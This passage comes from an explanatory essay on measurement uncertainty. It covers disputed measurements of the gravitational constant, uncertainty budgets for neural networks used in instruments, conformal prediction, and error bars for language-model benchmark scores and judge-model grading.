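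These values come from one laboratory and one apparatus, yet their Birge ratio is 2.9, so any single value for G depends on how one combines them. The free mode gives the higher value for both materials, by 57 parts per million for copper and 150 for sapphire. An error in a scale factor, such as a wrong voltage calibration, would change all torques by the same fraction. The gravitational torque on the sapphire masses was less than half that on the copper ones, so a scale error would have made the difference in torque between the modes less than half as large for sapphire. The difference was about 2 × 10⁻¹² newton metres for both. Kumar concludes that a constant extra torque describes the data much better than a scale error. Four differences are not many, and they do not show which mode is wrong or where the torque comes from, but a team looking for the cause now has reason to look for a constant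 extra torque.

Kumar also asks whether the older measurements could have predicted how far off NIST's would be. Fifteen of the sixteen, leaving out the BIPM value, which came from the same balance as NIST's, suggest enlarging stated uncertainties by a factor of 3.0. NIST's four results still conflict with the older ones if only the older uncertainties are enlarged, but not if NIST's are enlarged by the same factor. For G, at least, the record of past disagreement seems a better guide to a new result's reliability than the new budget alone.

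### How often stated uncertainties are too small

G is unusually hard to measure, because gravity is weak and everything in the laboratory exerts it, including the experimenters. A wider survey shows that the problem is not confined to it. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories in fields from chemistry to toxicology. For measurements of the same quantity, he calculated the differences in units of their stated uncertainties. For two independent results this is

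z = (x₁ − x₂) / √(u₁² + u₂²).

If the errors were normal and the uncertainties correct, z would lie beyond ±5 about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times as often, which would be about once in 17. The differences followed t-distributions with very heavy tails, many of them close to a Cauchy distribution, the t-distribution with one degree of freedom. An engineer would use that distribution for the mean of two readings. If the errors followed a Cauchy distribution with the stated uncertainty as its scale, an interval of plus or minus two uncertainties would contain the true value about 70 per cent of the time instead of 95.

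Medical researchers evaluated their uncertainties about as well as physicists did. Henrion and Fischhoff had already found overconfidence in 1986 by comparing older values of physical constants with later, better ones.

Bailey's method can't detect a mistaken correction that several laboratories have copied, because their results agree and the uncertainties look sound. Typing errors and small differences in what the laboratories measured have the opposite effect, making uncertainties look too small. Even so, the survey weakens one part of JCGM's case against "safe" values, because honest best estimates of uncertainty have evidently been too small rather often. But much of the problem is in the tails, where doubling every uncertainty would do little about a result that is off by twenty times its stated uncertainty.

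### Checks that can find an unlisted error

The most direct check is to compare different laboratories' measurements of the same object or constant. Each laboratory uses its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty, and the organisers calculate a statistic such as z or the Birge ratio. In July 2026 NIST listed a comparison by Konrad, Arumugam and colleagues of three tabletop Kibble balances, which weigh small masses against an electromagnetic force. The comparison used two sets of weights from independent makers, which makes it easier to tell a defective set from a defective balance.

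A comparison between laboratories can catch a fault that only one of them has. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed the same beam with a different detector, and OPERA's corrected short-bunch result agrees with theirs. A loose cable in one detector would have made the two results disagree, but an error in CERN's timing of the protons could have shifted both equally. A disagreement also doesn't show which laboratory is wrong.

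Independent methods within one laboratory can catch errors that affect the methods differently. *Determination of the Gravitational Constant Using a BIPM Balance* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2022) gives this reason for using the torsion balance in two modes. The modes still share the source masses, the suspension and much of the calibration, so the agreement between BIPM's two results was little evidence against errors in those parts. OPERA also measured its fibre delay by two quite different methods, a light signal and a portable clock, but both measurements were out of date by the time the neutrinos arrived.

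Blind analysis is meant to keep researchers' expectations from influencing their results. People tend to search for mistakes while a result looks odd and stop once it looks right, which pulls new results towards old ones. To prevent this, the OPERA team first analysed its data with outdated delay values, which gave a meaningless early arrival of 1,043.4 ns. The team applied corrections of 985.6 ns only after completing the calibrations, which reduced the figure to 57.8 ns. NIST's measurement of G was also blind. Blinding can stop a team from choosing corrections to suit the answer, but it can't fix a wrong correction, such as the one OPERA used for the fibre delay.

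Published budgets also let outsiders look for missing rows and recalculate a result when somebody discovers a new effect. Kumar's analysis of the extra torque used tables that the NIST team had printed. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012) corrected a 1982 value of G for the damping bias that Kuroda described thirteen years after the experiment. That correction depends on how quickly the balance's swings die away, so nobody can apply it unless that rate is on record.

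## A neural network inside a measuring instrument

Kuroda found the damping bias in measurements of G by questioning an assumption in a formula that physicists had written. Some instruments now rely on a formula that a computer learns from examples and stores as a large set of adjusted numbers, so an engineer cannot read through it looking for a doubtful assumption.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's metrology institute, uses a small learned model in a thermometer. A thermocouple produces a voltage that depends on temperature, and a calibration relates the two. High temperatures degrade the thermocouple, so the same temperature gradually produces a different voltage. NPL's self-validating thermocouple contains a tiny metal ingot that reveals this drift. As the furnace heats up, the ingot stays at its melting temperature until all of it has melted, so the reading levels off.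 The difference between that reading and the known melting temperature is the drift, and the user can correct for it without removing the thermocouple. EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, puts the uncertainty of such thermocouples below 1 °C at temperatures above 1,300 °C.

People used to find the start of the plateau by eye. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes an NPL algorithm that finds it automatically and calculates its uncertainty. The learned model has only a few parameters, which describe the shape of the plateau, so an engineer can check its answer against the curve. In other instruments, a neural network calculates the measured value, so the network's error belongs in the uncertainty budget.

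### What the Guide assumes about the formula

In a conventional budget, the engineer passes the uncertainties of the inputs through a trusted formula. For the gauge block, the formula came from how metals expand, and its error was tiny compared with the doubt about the temperatures. Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, trace this practice to the Guide's assumption that definitional uncertainty is negligible, in which they include doubt about the formula. Their 2026 sequel distinguishes definitional uncertainty from model uncertainty more clearly. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the function linking inputs to result is right. A power station's output is well defined even if a network predicts it badly, so the network's error is model uncertainty.

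A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network's predictions for a set of examples are close to the known answers.

The result depends on the number and accuracy of the examples, where the adjustment happened to stop, and where the new input lies. A network that is accurate where it had many examples can be poor where it had few or none. Adel and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating blindly, and argue that uncertainty about the model is often larger for a learned model than for one based on physics.

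Suppose a network converts a sensor's reading into a result, and the result changes by 0.8 units for each unit of the reading. If the reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.5, it contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the result's uncertainty. Comparisons with reference values show that the network has a standard uncertainty of 0.6. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.72. An engineer who propagated only the sensor's uncertainty would report 0.4, little more than half the combined value. A perfect sensor would only reduce the total to 0.6.

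### A flat network and an uncertainty of zero

The omission is worst where the network's output does not change with its input. Suppose the true relation between reading x and result y is y = 12 + 0.8x, and all the training examples had readings between 10 and 30. A network with a single unit could learn

y = 20 + 0.8 · max(0, x − 10).

The network matches the true relation exactly across the range of the examples. At x = 15, for instance, both give 24. But the network gives 20 for every reading below 10, so at x = 5, where the true value is 16, it is wrong by 4 units. The sensitivity coefficient is zero for these readings, so the sensor's uncertainty adds nothing to the calculated uncertainty of the result.

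The first-order formula also gave an uncertainty of zero for the microwave power meter, and a Monte Carlo simulation corrected it. A simulation does not help here, because practically all simulated readings around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 lie below 10, and the network returns 20 every time. The zero correctly describes how much the sensor's error changes the network's output, but it does not show whether that output is right.

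Better propagation methods have the same limit. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, derive exact results that make simulation unnecessary for networks with one hidden layer of such units. They point out that a tester who can only feed inputs into a finished network can feasibly propagate uncertainty only through the network as it stands. Such a tester can still compare the outputs with known values, which is the basis of Angrisani and colleagues' method.

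### Calibrating the network like an instrument

The engineers first train the network, then calibrate it against known reference values of the measurand, as a laboratory would calibrate an instrument. For each reference value, they feed in 30 different sets of inputs that should all lead to that value. The difference between the reference value and the mean of the 30 predictions is the network's bias, and the scatter of the predictions gives a Type A standard uncertainty. The engineers fit a straight line to the results and use it to correct later predictions for the bias. Finally, they use the network with real sensors, propagate the sensors' uncertainties through it by Monte Carlo simulation, and compare the resulting uncertainty component with the network's own.

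Angrisani and colleagues first tried this on a circuit whose formula they already knew. The circuit determines an unknown resistance between 100 and 5,000 ohms from three other resistances and two voltages, with a target uncertainty of 1 per cent. They used the formula to generate 5,000 training examples, with the unknown resistance in steps of 100 ohms and a little noise in one voltage. After training, the network's own standard uncertainty came close to the 1 per cent limit at many resistances. They then reduced the steps to 1 ohm, which gave 490,000 examples, and trained a new network. Its root-mean-square error was 17 ohms, compared with 84 for the first. When they measured a real 1,100-ohm resistor, only the second network agreed with the formula within the stated uncertainties.

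That test was possible only because a formula existed. The second case is a power station with gas and steam turbines, where a physical formula would require solving a complicated set of thermodynamic equations. The network instead predicts the station's output, between 420 and 496 MW, from the air's temperature, pressure and humidity and the condenser vacuum. The data are public, and the engineers added noise to represent the unknown errors of the original instruments.

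With 10 per cent noise, most predictions fell between 440 and 470 MW, although the reference values ran from about 430 to 475, so the bias was largest at the ends of the range. Noisy inputs commonly have this effect, because when extreme readings are unreliable, predicting a value nearer the middle gives a smaller average error. Halving the noise brought the predictions closer to the full range. The network's own standard uncertainty was then 0.14 per cent, compared with 0.77 per cent from the sensors, and Angrisani and colleagues judged the network's contribution negligible.

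That conclusion depended on the sensors as much as on the network. In *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) reuse the power station example with a network of the same size and accuracy but assume different sensors. For an output of about 450 MW, these sensors contribute 1.5 MW of uncertainty, where the earlier ones would have contributed roughly 3.5 MW, so the network's 0.6 MW is no longer clearly negligible.

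The sequel combines the two components with a nested simulation. The computer draws a set of inputs from the sensors' distributions and runs the network. It looks up the result on the calibration diagram, which gives the bias and scatter for a prediction of that size, and draws many values from the corresponding distribution. It repeats this for many sets of inputs, then calculates the mean, standard deviation and shortest 95 per cent interval of the pooled values. The sequel's second example uses a different kind of network to estimate the charge left in a lithium-ion battery from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature.

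| | Power station | Battery charge |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 451.0 MW | 85.8% |
| Standard uncertainty from the sensors | 1.5 MW | 1.4% |
| Standard uncertainty from the network | 0.6 MW | 0.3% |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 1.7 MW | 1.5% |
| 95% interval, sensors only | 448.3 to 453.4 MW | 83.5 to 88.1% |
| 95% interval, root sum of squares and normal distribution | 447.8 to 454.4 MW | 83.0 to 88.6% |
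| 95% interval, nested simulation | 448.0 to 454.1 MW | 83.5 to 88.4% |
| Root-mean-square error of the network | 4.7 MW | 2.69% |

The rounded components would give totals of 1.6 MW and 1.4 per cent, so the printed totals presumably come from unrounded values. For the power station, the nested simulation gives an interval a fifth wider than the one based on sensor uncertainty alone. Its standard uncertainty is almost the same as the one obtained by adding the squares of the components. The main benefit of the simulation is that its interval follows the real shape of the distribution.

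### One prediction or the mean of thirty

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the others. If the network's predictions typically miss by 4.7 MW, a combined standard uncertainty of 1.7 MW looks too small.

The likely reason is a division by √30. In their first paper, Angrisani and colleagues define the network's component as the dispersion of the mean of the 30 predictions. The gauge-block laboratory was right to divide the scatter of its readings by √5 because it reported the mean of five readings, but the network makes only one prediction in use. If the later values follow the same definition, 0.6 MW for the mean implies a scatter of 0.6 × √30 = 3.3 MW for a single prediction, and the combined standard uncertainty would be about 3.6 MW. For the battery, the same calculation gives 2.2 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

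These larger figures may be somewhat too high for the power station. Its calibration inputs contained simulated noise, so the scatter of the predictions already includes some sensor error, and adding the sensors' uncertainty counts part of that error twice. An engineer could check this by applying the method to several hundred recorded cases that the network has not seen and counting how often the 95 per cent interval contains the recorded output.

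Another weakness of the calibration diagram is that the engineer looks up the uncertainty by the network's output, not its inputs. The one-unit network gives 20 for a reading of 10, where it is exactly right, and also for a reading of 5, where it is off by 4. If the calibration cases all had readings above 10, the diagram would show low uncertainty at an output of 20, and the engineer would apply it to both readings.

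### Other ways to estimate the network's error

The simplest estimate comes from held-out cases, which are examples with known answers that the engineers keep out of the training. The differences between the answers and the predictions are the residuals, and their root mean square is a standard uncertainty for a single prediction. It includes every error that affected those cases, including sensor errors, so the engineers should not add the sensors' uncertainty again unless the sensors in use are worse than those that recorded the held-out cases. But it is an average over the whole range, so it may be too large in the middle and too small at the ends.

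A network can also learn how its error varies. Kucharski, Gąska and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, give a network for surface roughness two outputs, a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ. For a true value y, training minimises the average of

log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

A small σ makes the second term large whenever the prediction misses, and a large σ makes the first term large. The best compromise is a σ that matches the typical error for inputs of that kind. Where the training data has no examples, training does not constrain σ, and it can be as wrong as μ.

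Kucharski and colleagues also train networks to predict the uncertainties stated with the original roughness measurements. The networks reproduce about 99 per cent of the variation in these uncertainties for two quantities, but only 49 per cent for a measure of roundness. Even a network that reproduced all of the variation would only have learned the stated uncertainties, and Bailey's survey found that stated uncertainties are often too small.

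An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, for instance from different random starting weights. If five of them predict 451, 449, 454, 450 and 452 MW, the standard deviation of 1.9 MW estimates the uncertainty left after training. This estimate needs no reference value for the new case, and the networks often disagree more where training examples were scarce. But networks trained on the same data can share an error, just as ten tape measures from one production line can.

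Ensembles are also convenient when the prediction goes into a further calculation. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) recommends them for simulations in which a network supplies the energy of a group of atoms. The researcher repeats the later calculation with each network and takes the spread of the final results. This automatically allows for errors that a network repeats at every step. The paper adds that very long simulations are pointless if the uncertainty due to the network stays above a certain level, which is the same kind of limit that the householder reached with one tape.

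In a Bayesian network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Training starts from a prior distribution and updates it with the examples, and the spread of predictions over all plausible weights gives the model uncertainty. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so engineers approximate it. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, sets randomly chosen weights to zero during both training and use, and repeats each prediction many times. Thompson, Jagan and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty evaluation for machine learning*, compared it with ensembles and with Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that does not use a network, and used the results to draw up requirements for metrology. According to Adel and colleagues, the most basic requirement is that the model should fit the data properly, since its uncertainty estimate will also be wrong if it has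 missed a relationship. They add that methods that need little enough computation for large networks are usually less rigorous.

### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction turns held-out residuals into an interval with a guarantee, and it works with any of these networks. Suppose the engineers hold out 99 calibration cases. They sort the absolute values of the residuals and take the 95th smallest, say 8 MW. For a new case, they report the prediction ± 8 MW as a 95 per cent interval.

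If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 8 MW. In general, for n calibration cases and a coverage probability of 1 − α, the engineers take the residual at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α.

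The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to have arrived in any order. This condition fails if the engineers calibrate in summer and use the network in winter. The argument does not assume a normal distribution, an accurate network or a large number of cases. An inaccurate network has large residuals, so it gets a wide interval.

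Kucharski and colleagues describe the guarantee as marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases. If one case in ten were hard, and the interval contained the true value in 99 per cent of easy cases but only 59 per cent of hard ones, coverage would still average 95 per cent. Dividing each residual by an estimate of its typical size, such as σ, can make coverage more even across cases, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

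A conformal interval also lacks an error budget. It covers the combined effect of the sensors and the network without separating them, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether to buy a better sensor or collect more examples.

### When the result is a category

Some learned models return a category such as "forest" or "cropland" instead of a number. These categories have no order and no distances between them, so they have no mean or standard deviation. The third edition of the metrologists' vocabulary states that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties". *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes including them by having the classifier return a probability for every class and using this list of probabilities in place of the distribution of a measured quantity.

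Five sources of uncertainty affect the list. The training data contain errors, both in the inputs and in the labels. The inputs may not contain enough information to tell the classes apart. The engineers may have chosen an unsuitable type of model, and the model's parameters are uncertain. The new input also has its own measurement uncertainty.

To express the doubt as one number, Bilson and colleagues compare several statistics that are 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. The most common is the entropy. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

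H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K.

Another, Wilcox's variation ratio, uses only the probability of the most likely class, p_max:

W = 1 − (K·p_max − 1)/(K − 1).

| Probabilities | Entropy | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.50, then five classes at 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.50, 0.46, then four classes at 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The last two rows have the same leading class with the same probability, so their variation ratios are equal. The entropy is lower in the last row because the answer is almost certainly one of two classes, but the leading class is much further ahead of the second in the row above. Which statistic is more useful depends on whether the user needs the single best class or a short list.

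For further calculations, Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on all the probabilities. If the later quantity has mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ when class k is correct, its overall mean is μ = Σ pₖμₖ and its variance is

u² = Σ pₖσₖ² + Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ)².

Suppose a plot of land stores 10 units of carbon if it is forest and 2 if it is cropland, each with a standard uncertainty of 1, and the classifier gives forest a probability of 0.75. The mean is 8 units and the variance is 1 + 0.75 × 2² + 0.25 × 6² = 13, so the standard uncertainty is 3.6, almost all of which comes from doubt about the class. The plot almost certainly does not store 8 units, because the distribution has peaks at 2 and 10. The mean is useful for adding up many plots if their classification errors are independent, but it is misleading for any single plot.

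All this depends on the probabilities being right. In one of their two case studies, Bilson and colleagues used a network with Monte Carlo dropout to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from 25-second recordings by an optical sensor on the skin. The network misclassified 21 per cent of the test recordings. Its probabilities did worse, scoring 0.87 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the score for always stating the overall frequency of each class. There were thousands of recordings, but the test data came from only 24 patients, and recordings of the same heart are likely to share errors.

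A better example is the classifier built by Kucharski and colleagues, which identifies which of five kinds of instrument produced a roughness measurement and is right 93 per cent of the time. Its confidence scores differed from its actual accuracy by only half a percentage point on average.

### What drift does, and how to recalibrate

The other case study by Bilson and colleagues shows that a good classifier can become much less accurate within a year. They trained a statistical model on satellite images of a 20 km square in Scotland, taken on 1 June 2020, to recognise forest, cropland, grassland and settlements. It misclassified 1.2 per cent of other pixels from the same day. On images of the same area from 1 June 2021, the error rate was 5.7 per cent, although they had selected pixels whose land cover they believed to be stable.

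The model's probabilities became less certain in 2021, but not by enough to reflect the increase in errors. The score that penalizes confident mistakes rose sevenfold, from 0.08 to 0.57, while the error rate rose less than fivefold, which suggests that the model was more confident in its mistakes than before. A user with only the 2021 images and the model's probabilities could not have known how much to distrust the probabilities.

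Drift removes the conformal guarantee in the same way, because the new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the residuals follow a normal distribution and the 95 per cent interval is ± 8 MW. If a drifting sensor shifts every prediction by 4 MW, the reported interval stays at ± 8 MW but contains the true value only 83 per cent of the time. If the shift is 8 MW, it contains the true value only half the time.

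Ensembles and Bayesian networks may flag inputs that differ from the training examples, but readings from a drifting sensor often look normal. A thermocouple that reads 5 °C too low still produces an ordinary voltage, so all the networks in an ensemble can give the same wrong answer.

NPL's thermocouple avoids this problem because it has a built-in reference, which must also withstand the furnace. Tucker et al. (2018), in *Integrated self validating thermocouples with a reference temperature up to 1329 C*, found that a nickel-carbon alloy was much more robust than a cobalt-carbon one in a graphite crucible. For a learned model, the equivalent of this reference is a supply of new cases with known answers. Engineers at the power station could compare the network's predictions with the metered output every month, while for land cover somebody would have to visit a sample of the plots each year.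 If the residuals have grown, the engineers can calculate a new conformal interval from the recent cases or retrain the network.

Engineers can learn more from a single reference point about a thermocouple than about a network. They have studied how thermocouples drift, so they can infer something about the error at nearby temperatures from the error at the melting temperature. A network may be right at the point they check and wrong a short distance away, so they need reference cases from across the range in which they use it. Conformal prediction also requires a minimum number of cases. With fewer than 19 recent cases, the rank in the formula for a 95 per cent interval exceeds the number of residuals, and the method gives no finite interval.

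## The score of a language model on a benchmark

A language model is a large neural network that writes text. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and usually report the percentage that each model gets right. The engineers at the power station could check their network against metered output, whereas a benchmark has an answer key or, for tasks such as essay writing, often only a rating from another language model.

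Many published scores have no uncertainty interval. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) surveyed thirteen well-known benchmarks and text-labelling studies. Only four reported an uncertainty that accounted for the choice of questions or votes. None of those that used a language model as grader accounted for the choice of grader.

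### Two measurands behind one percentage

Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 85 per cent. A reader may want to know the model's accuracy on these 200 questions or its accuracy on all questions of this kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards institute NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

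Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are different measurands, so they need different intervals. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. This is the only source of scatter for benchmark accuracy. The interval for generalized accuracy must also account for the possibility that the 200 questions were easier or harder than most.

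If a language model answers a question correctly with probability x, the variance of a single answer is x(1 − x). The average of x(1 − x) over all questions is the variation within questions, and the variance of x is the variation between them. When answers are either right or wrong, the two add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. At one extreme, model A always answers the same 170 of 200 questions correctly and always fails the other 30. At the other, model B has an 85 per cent chance on every question. Both have p = 0.85, so the total for each is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. All of it lies between questions for model A and within questions for model B.

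| Standard uncertainty, in percentage points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 0 | 2.5 |
| Benchmark accuracy, mean of ten runs | 0 | 0.8 |
| Generalized accuracy, one run | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Generalized accuracy, mean of ten runs | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The usual formula, s/√n, gives a standard error of 2.5 points for both models after one run. That is correct for generalized accuracy but far too large for the benchmark accuracy of model A. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

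A model's benchmark score can vary both from run to run and with the choice of questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine reasoning, has only 37 questions. Five repeat runs gave a standard deviation of 0.08 on its scale, and the total for a single run, including the choice of questions, was 0.17. The choice of questions therefore contributes √(0.17² − 0.08²) = 0.15, and averaging more runs cannot bring the total below that. The comparison with people added further uncertainty because only five people took part. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95 per cent lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile.

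### Questions as a sample

NIST's distinction builds on earlier work at the AI developer Anthropic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as if they were drawn at random from an infinite "super-population" of similar questions. The score then estimates the mean over that population, with a standard uncertainty of s/√n.

The formula fails when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller therefore adds the products of the deviations for each pair of questions in the same group, just as the law of propagation adds covariances. For an Anthropic model, this raised the standard uncertainty on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about threefold. Since uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of independent questions, the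 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

Running each question several times reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a point. If the probabilities x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

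Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, to make its answers repeatable. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it was more likely to give before. Every x becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. More runs could have averaged away the original scatter, but they cannot reduce this added variance.

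Comparing two models on the same questions works better than comparing their separate scores, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If each score has a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points, the standard uncertainty of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 points when the errors are independent, but only 2.5 points when their correlation is 0.5. An evaluator gets this improvement by calculating the difference for each question before averaging.

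Experts write benchmark questions and editors discard some, so the questions are not drawn at random from a population. The formula is a Type A evaluation of a sampling process that never happened, and it gives little information about questions that the writers would not have thought of. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models support language teaching, calls its population hypothetical. It applies Miller's method to 1,000 tasks with three runs each and acknowledges that its intervals omit grading uncertainty.

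### Small sets of questions

Miller's intervals also assume that the mean of many answers follows a normal distribution, but difficult benchmarks often have few questions because experts are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks for models with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time.

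The failure is obvious when a model gets everything right. With 20 correct answers out of 20, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100 per cent, as if the model were known to be perfect. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, runs from 84 to 100 per cent. The Bayesian interval, which treats all accuracies as equally likely before taking the 20 answers into account, runs from 84 to 99.9 per cent.

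Their simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they repeated it for models expected to do well or badly, Bayesian coverage still did not generally fall below that of the normal formula. For small benchmarks with grouped questions, the intervals were too narrow even with Miller's correction, and only a Bayesian calculation that modelled the groups had the right coverage.

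With thousands of independent questions, the methods give similar intervals. The dispute is therefore about how to calculate one component of the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of questions. A better interval for that component still leaves out the other sources of uncertainty.

### Variation between and within questions

NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, such a model links the probability p of a correct answer to the ability a of the language model and the difficulty d of the question:

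log[p/(1 − p)] = a − d.

A language model with an ability of 2 answers a question of average difficulty, d = 0, correctly 88 per cent of the time, and a question with d = 2 half the time. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers and difficulties as random draws, usually from a normal distribution. Fitting it gives an estimate of how widely the difficulties vary, which is the variation between questions. The remaining randomness in each answer is the variation within questions. Generalized accuracy is the average of p, the probability of a correct answer, over the whole distribution of difficulties.

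NIST tested this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, including that question difficulties follow a normal distribution, which would poorly describe a benchmark with many trivial questions and a few nearly impossible ones. According to NIST, the fit also provides some ways to check its assumptions.

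The split between question-to-question and run-to-run variance can guide the next experiment. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. At this accuracy, the total variance of a right-or-wrong answer is about 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14. Differences between questions made up a larger share of this variance on the table problems than on the logic problems, where the models answered the same question less consistently. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the logic problems, while the table problems need more questions.

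The fitted difficulties can also reveal doubtful questions. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the fitted difficulties. Models may have difficulty with different questions than people do, but NIST also considers it possible that the labels are wrong even for people.

### When another model does the grading

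A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output. Evaluators use judges when no answer key exists or when a correct answer can take many forms. A judge can be biased, so its errors may not cancel.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct, and its specificity q₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it marks as incorrect. Evaluators estimate both from a calibration set that people have graded too. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge marks as correct a share

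p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

of all answers. Solving for θ gives the corrected score,

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/D, with D = q₀ + q₁ − 1.

Suppose the judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of correct answers (q₁ = 0.90) and 80 per cent of incorrect ones (q₀ = 0.80), and the model's true accuracy is 85 per cent. The judge then marks 79.5 per cent of the answers as correct. With 1,000 answers, the ordinary 95 per cent interval runs from 77 to 82 per cent, which excludes the true accuracy. The correction recovers the 85 per cent, but it adds two uncertain inputs to the formula, q₁ and q₀, each with a sensitivity coefficient. All the numbers in this budget are invented.

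| Input | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share marked correct, from 1,000 answers | 1.3 points | 1/D = 1.43 | 1.8 points |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct answers | 3.0 points | −θ/D = −1.21 | 3.6 points |
| Specificity, from 100 incorrect answers | 4.0 points | (1 − θ)/D = 0.21 | 0.9 points |
| Combined standard uncertainty | | | 4.2 points |

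This is an ordinary uncertainty budget, and it leads to the same kind of advice as the gauge block's. Even an unlimited number of test answers would reduce the total uncertainty only to 3.7 points, so the evaluator should instead have people grade more of the correct answers.

The coefficient 1/D also shows when a judge is too inaccurate to use. With D = 0.3, it multiplies the uncertainty of the judge's score by more than three. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting D with its own interval, and warns against using one calibration for several models without justification. Suppose the judge recognises 90 per cent of one model's correct answers but only 86 per cent of another's, perhaps because it penalises the second model's style. If both models are right 85 per cent of the time and the evaluator uses the first model's calibration for both, the corrected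 scores will be 85 and 80 per cent, a five-point difference that comes from the judge alone.

### Splitting the error among items, prompts and judges

Messing's "total evaluation error" framework includes error from the choice of judge model, the wording of the prompt and other settings that evaluators usually fix once and don't revisit. One of his experiments used a crossed design, in which each of 141 items was scored eight times under every combination of five prompts, three temperatures and three judge models, for a total of 50,760 scores.

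This arrangement allows a statistician to separate effects that a normal evaluation mixes together. If one judge gives lower scores than another to nearly every item, the difference is a main effect of the judge. If the two judges have the same average but disagree about which items deserve the high scores, that is an interaction between item and judge. The variance of the mean score then has the form

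u² = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(item × judge)/(N·J) + … ,

where N, P and J are the numbers of items, prompts and judges, and the dots stand for the other interactions and the random scatter between repetitions. Adding items reduces only the terms with N in the denominator. The terms for prompt and judge form a floor, like the error of the householder's tape.

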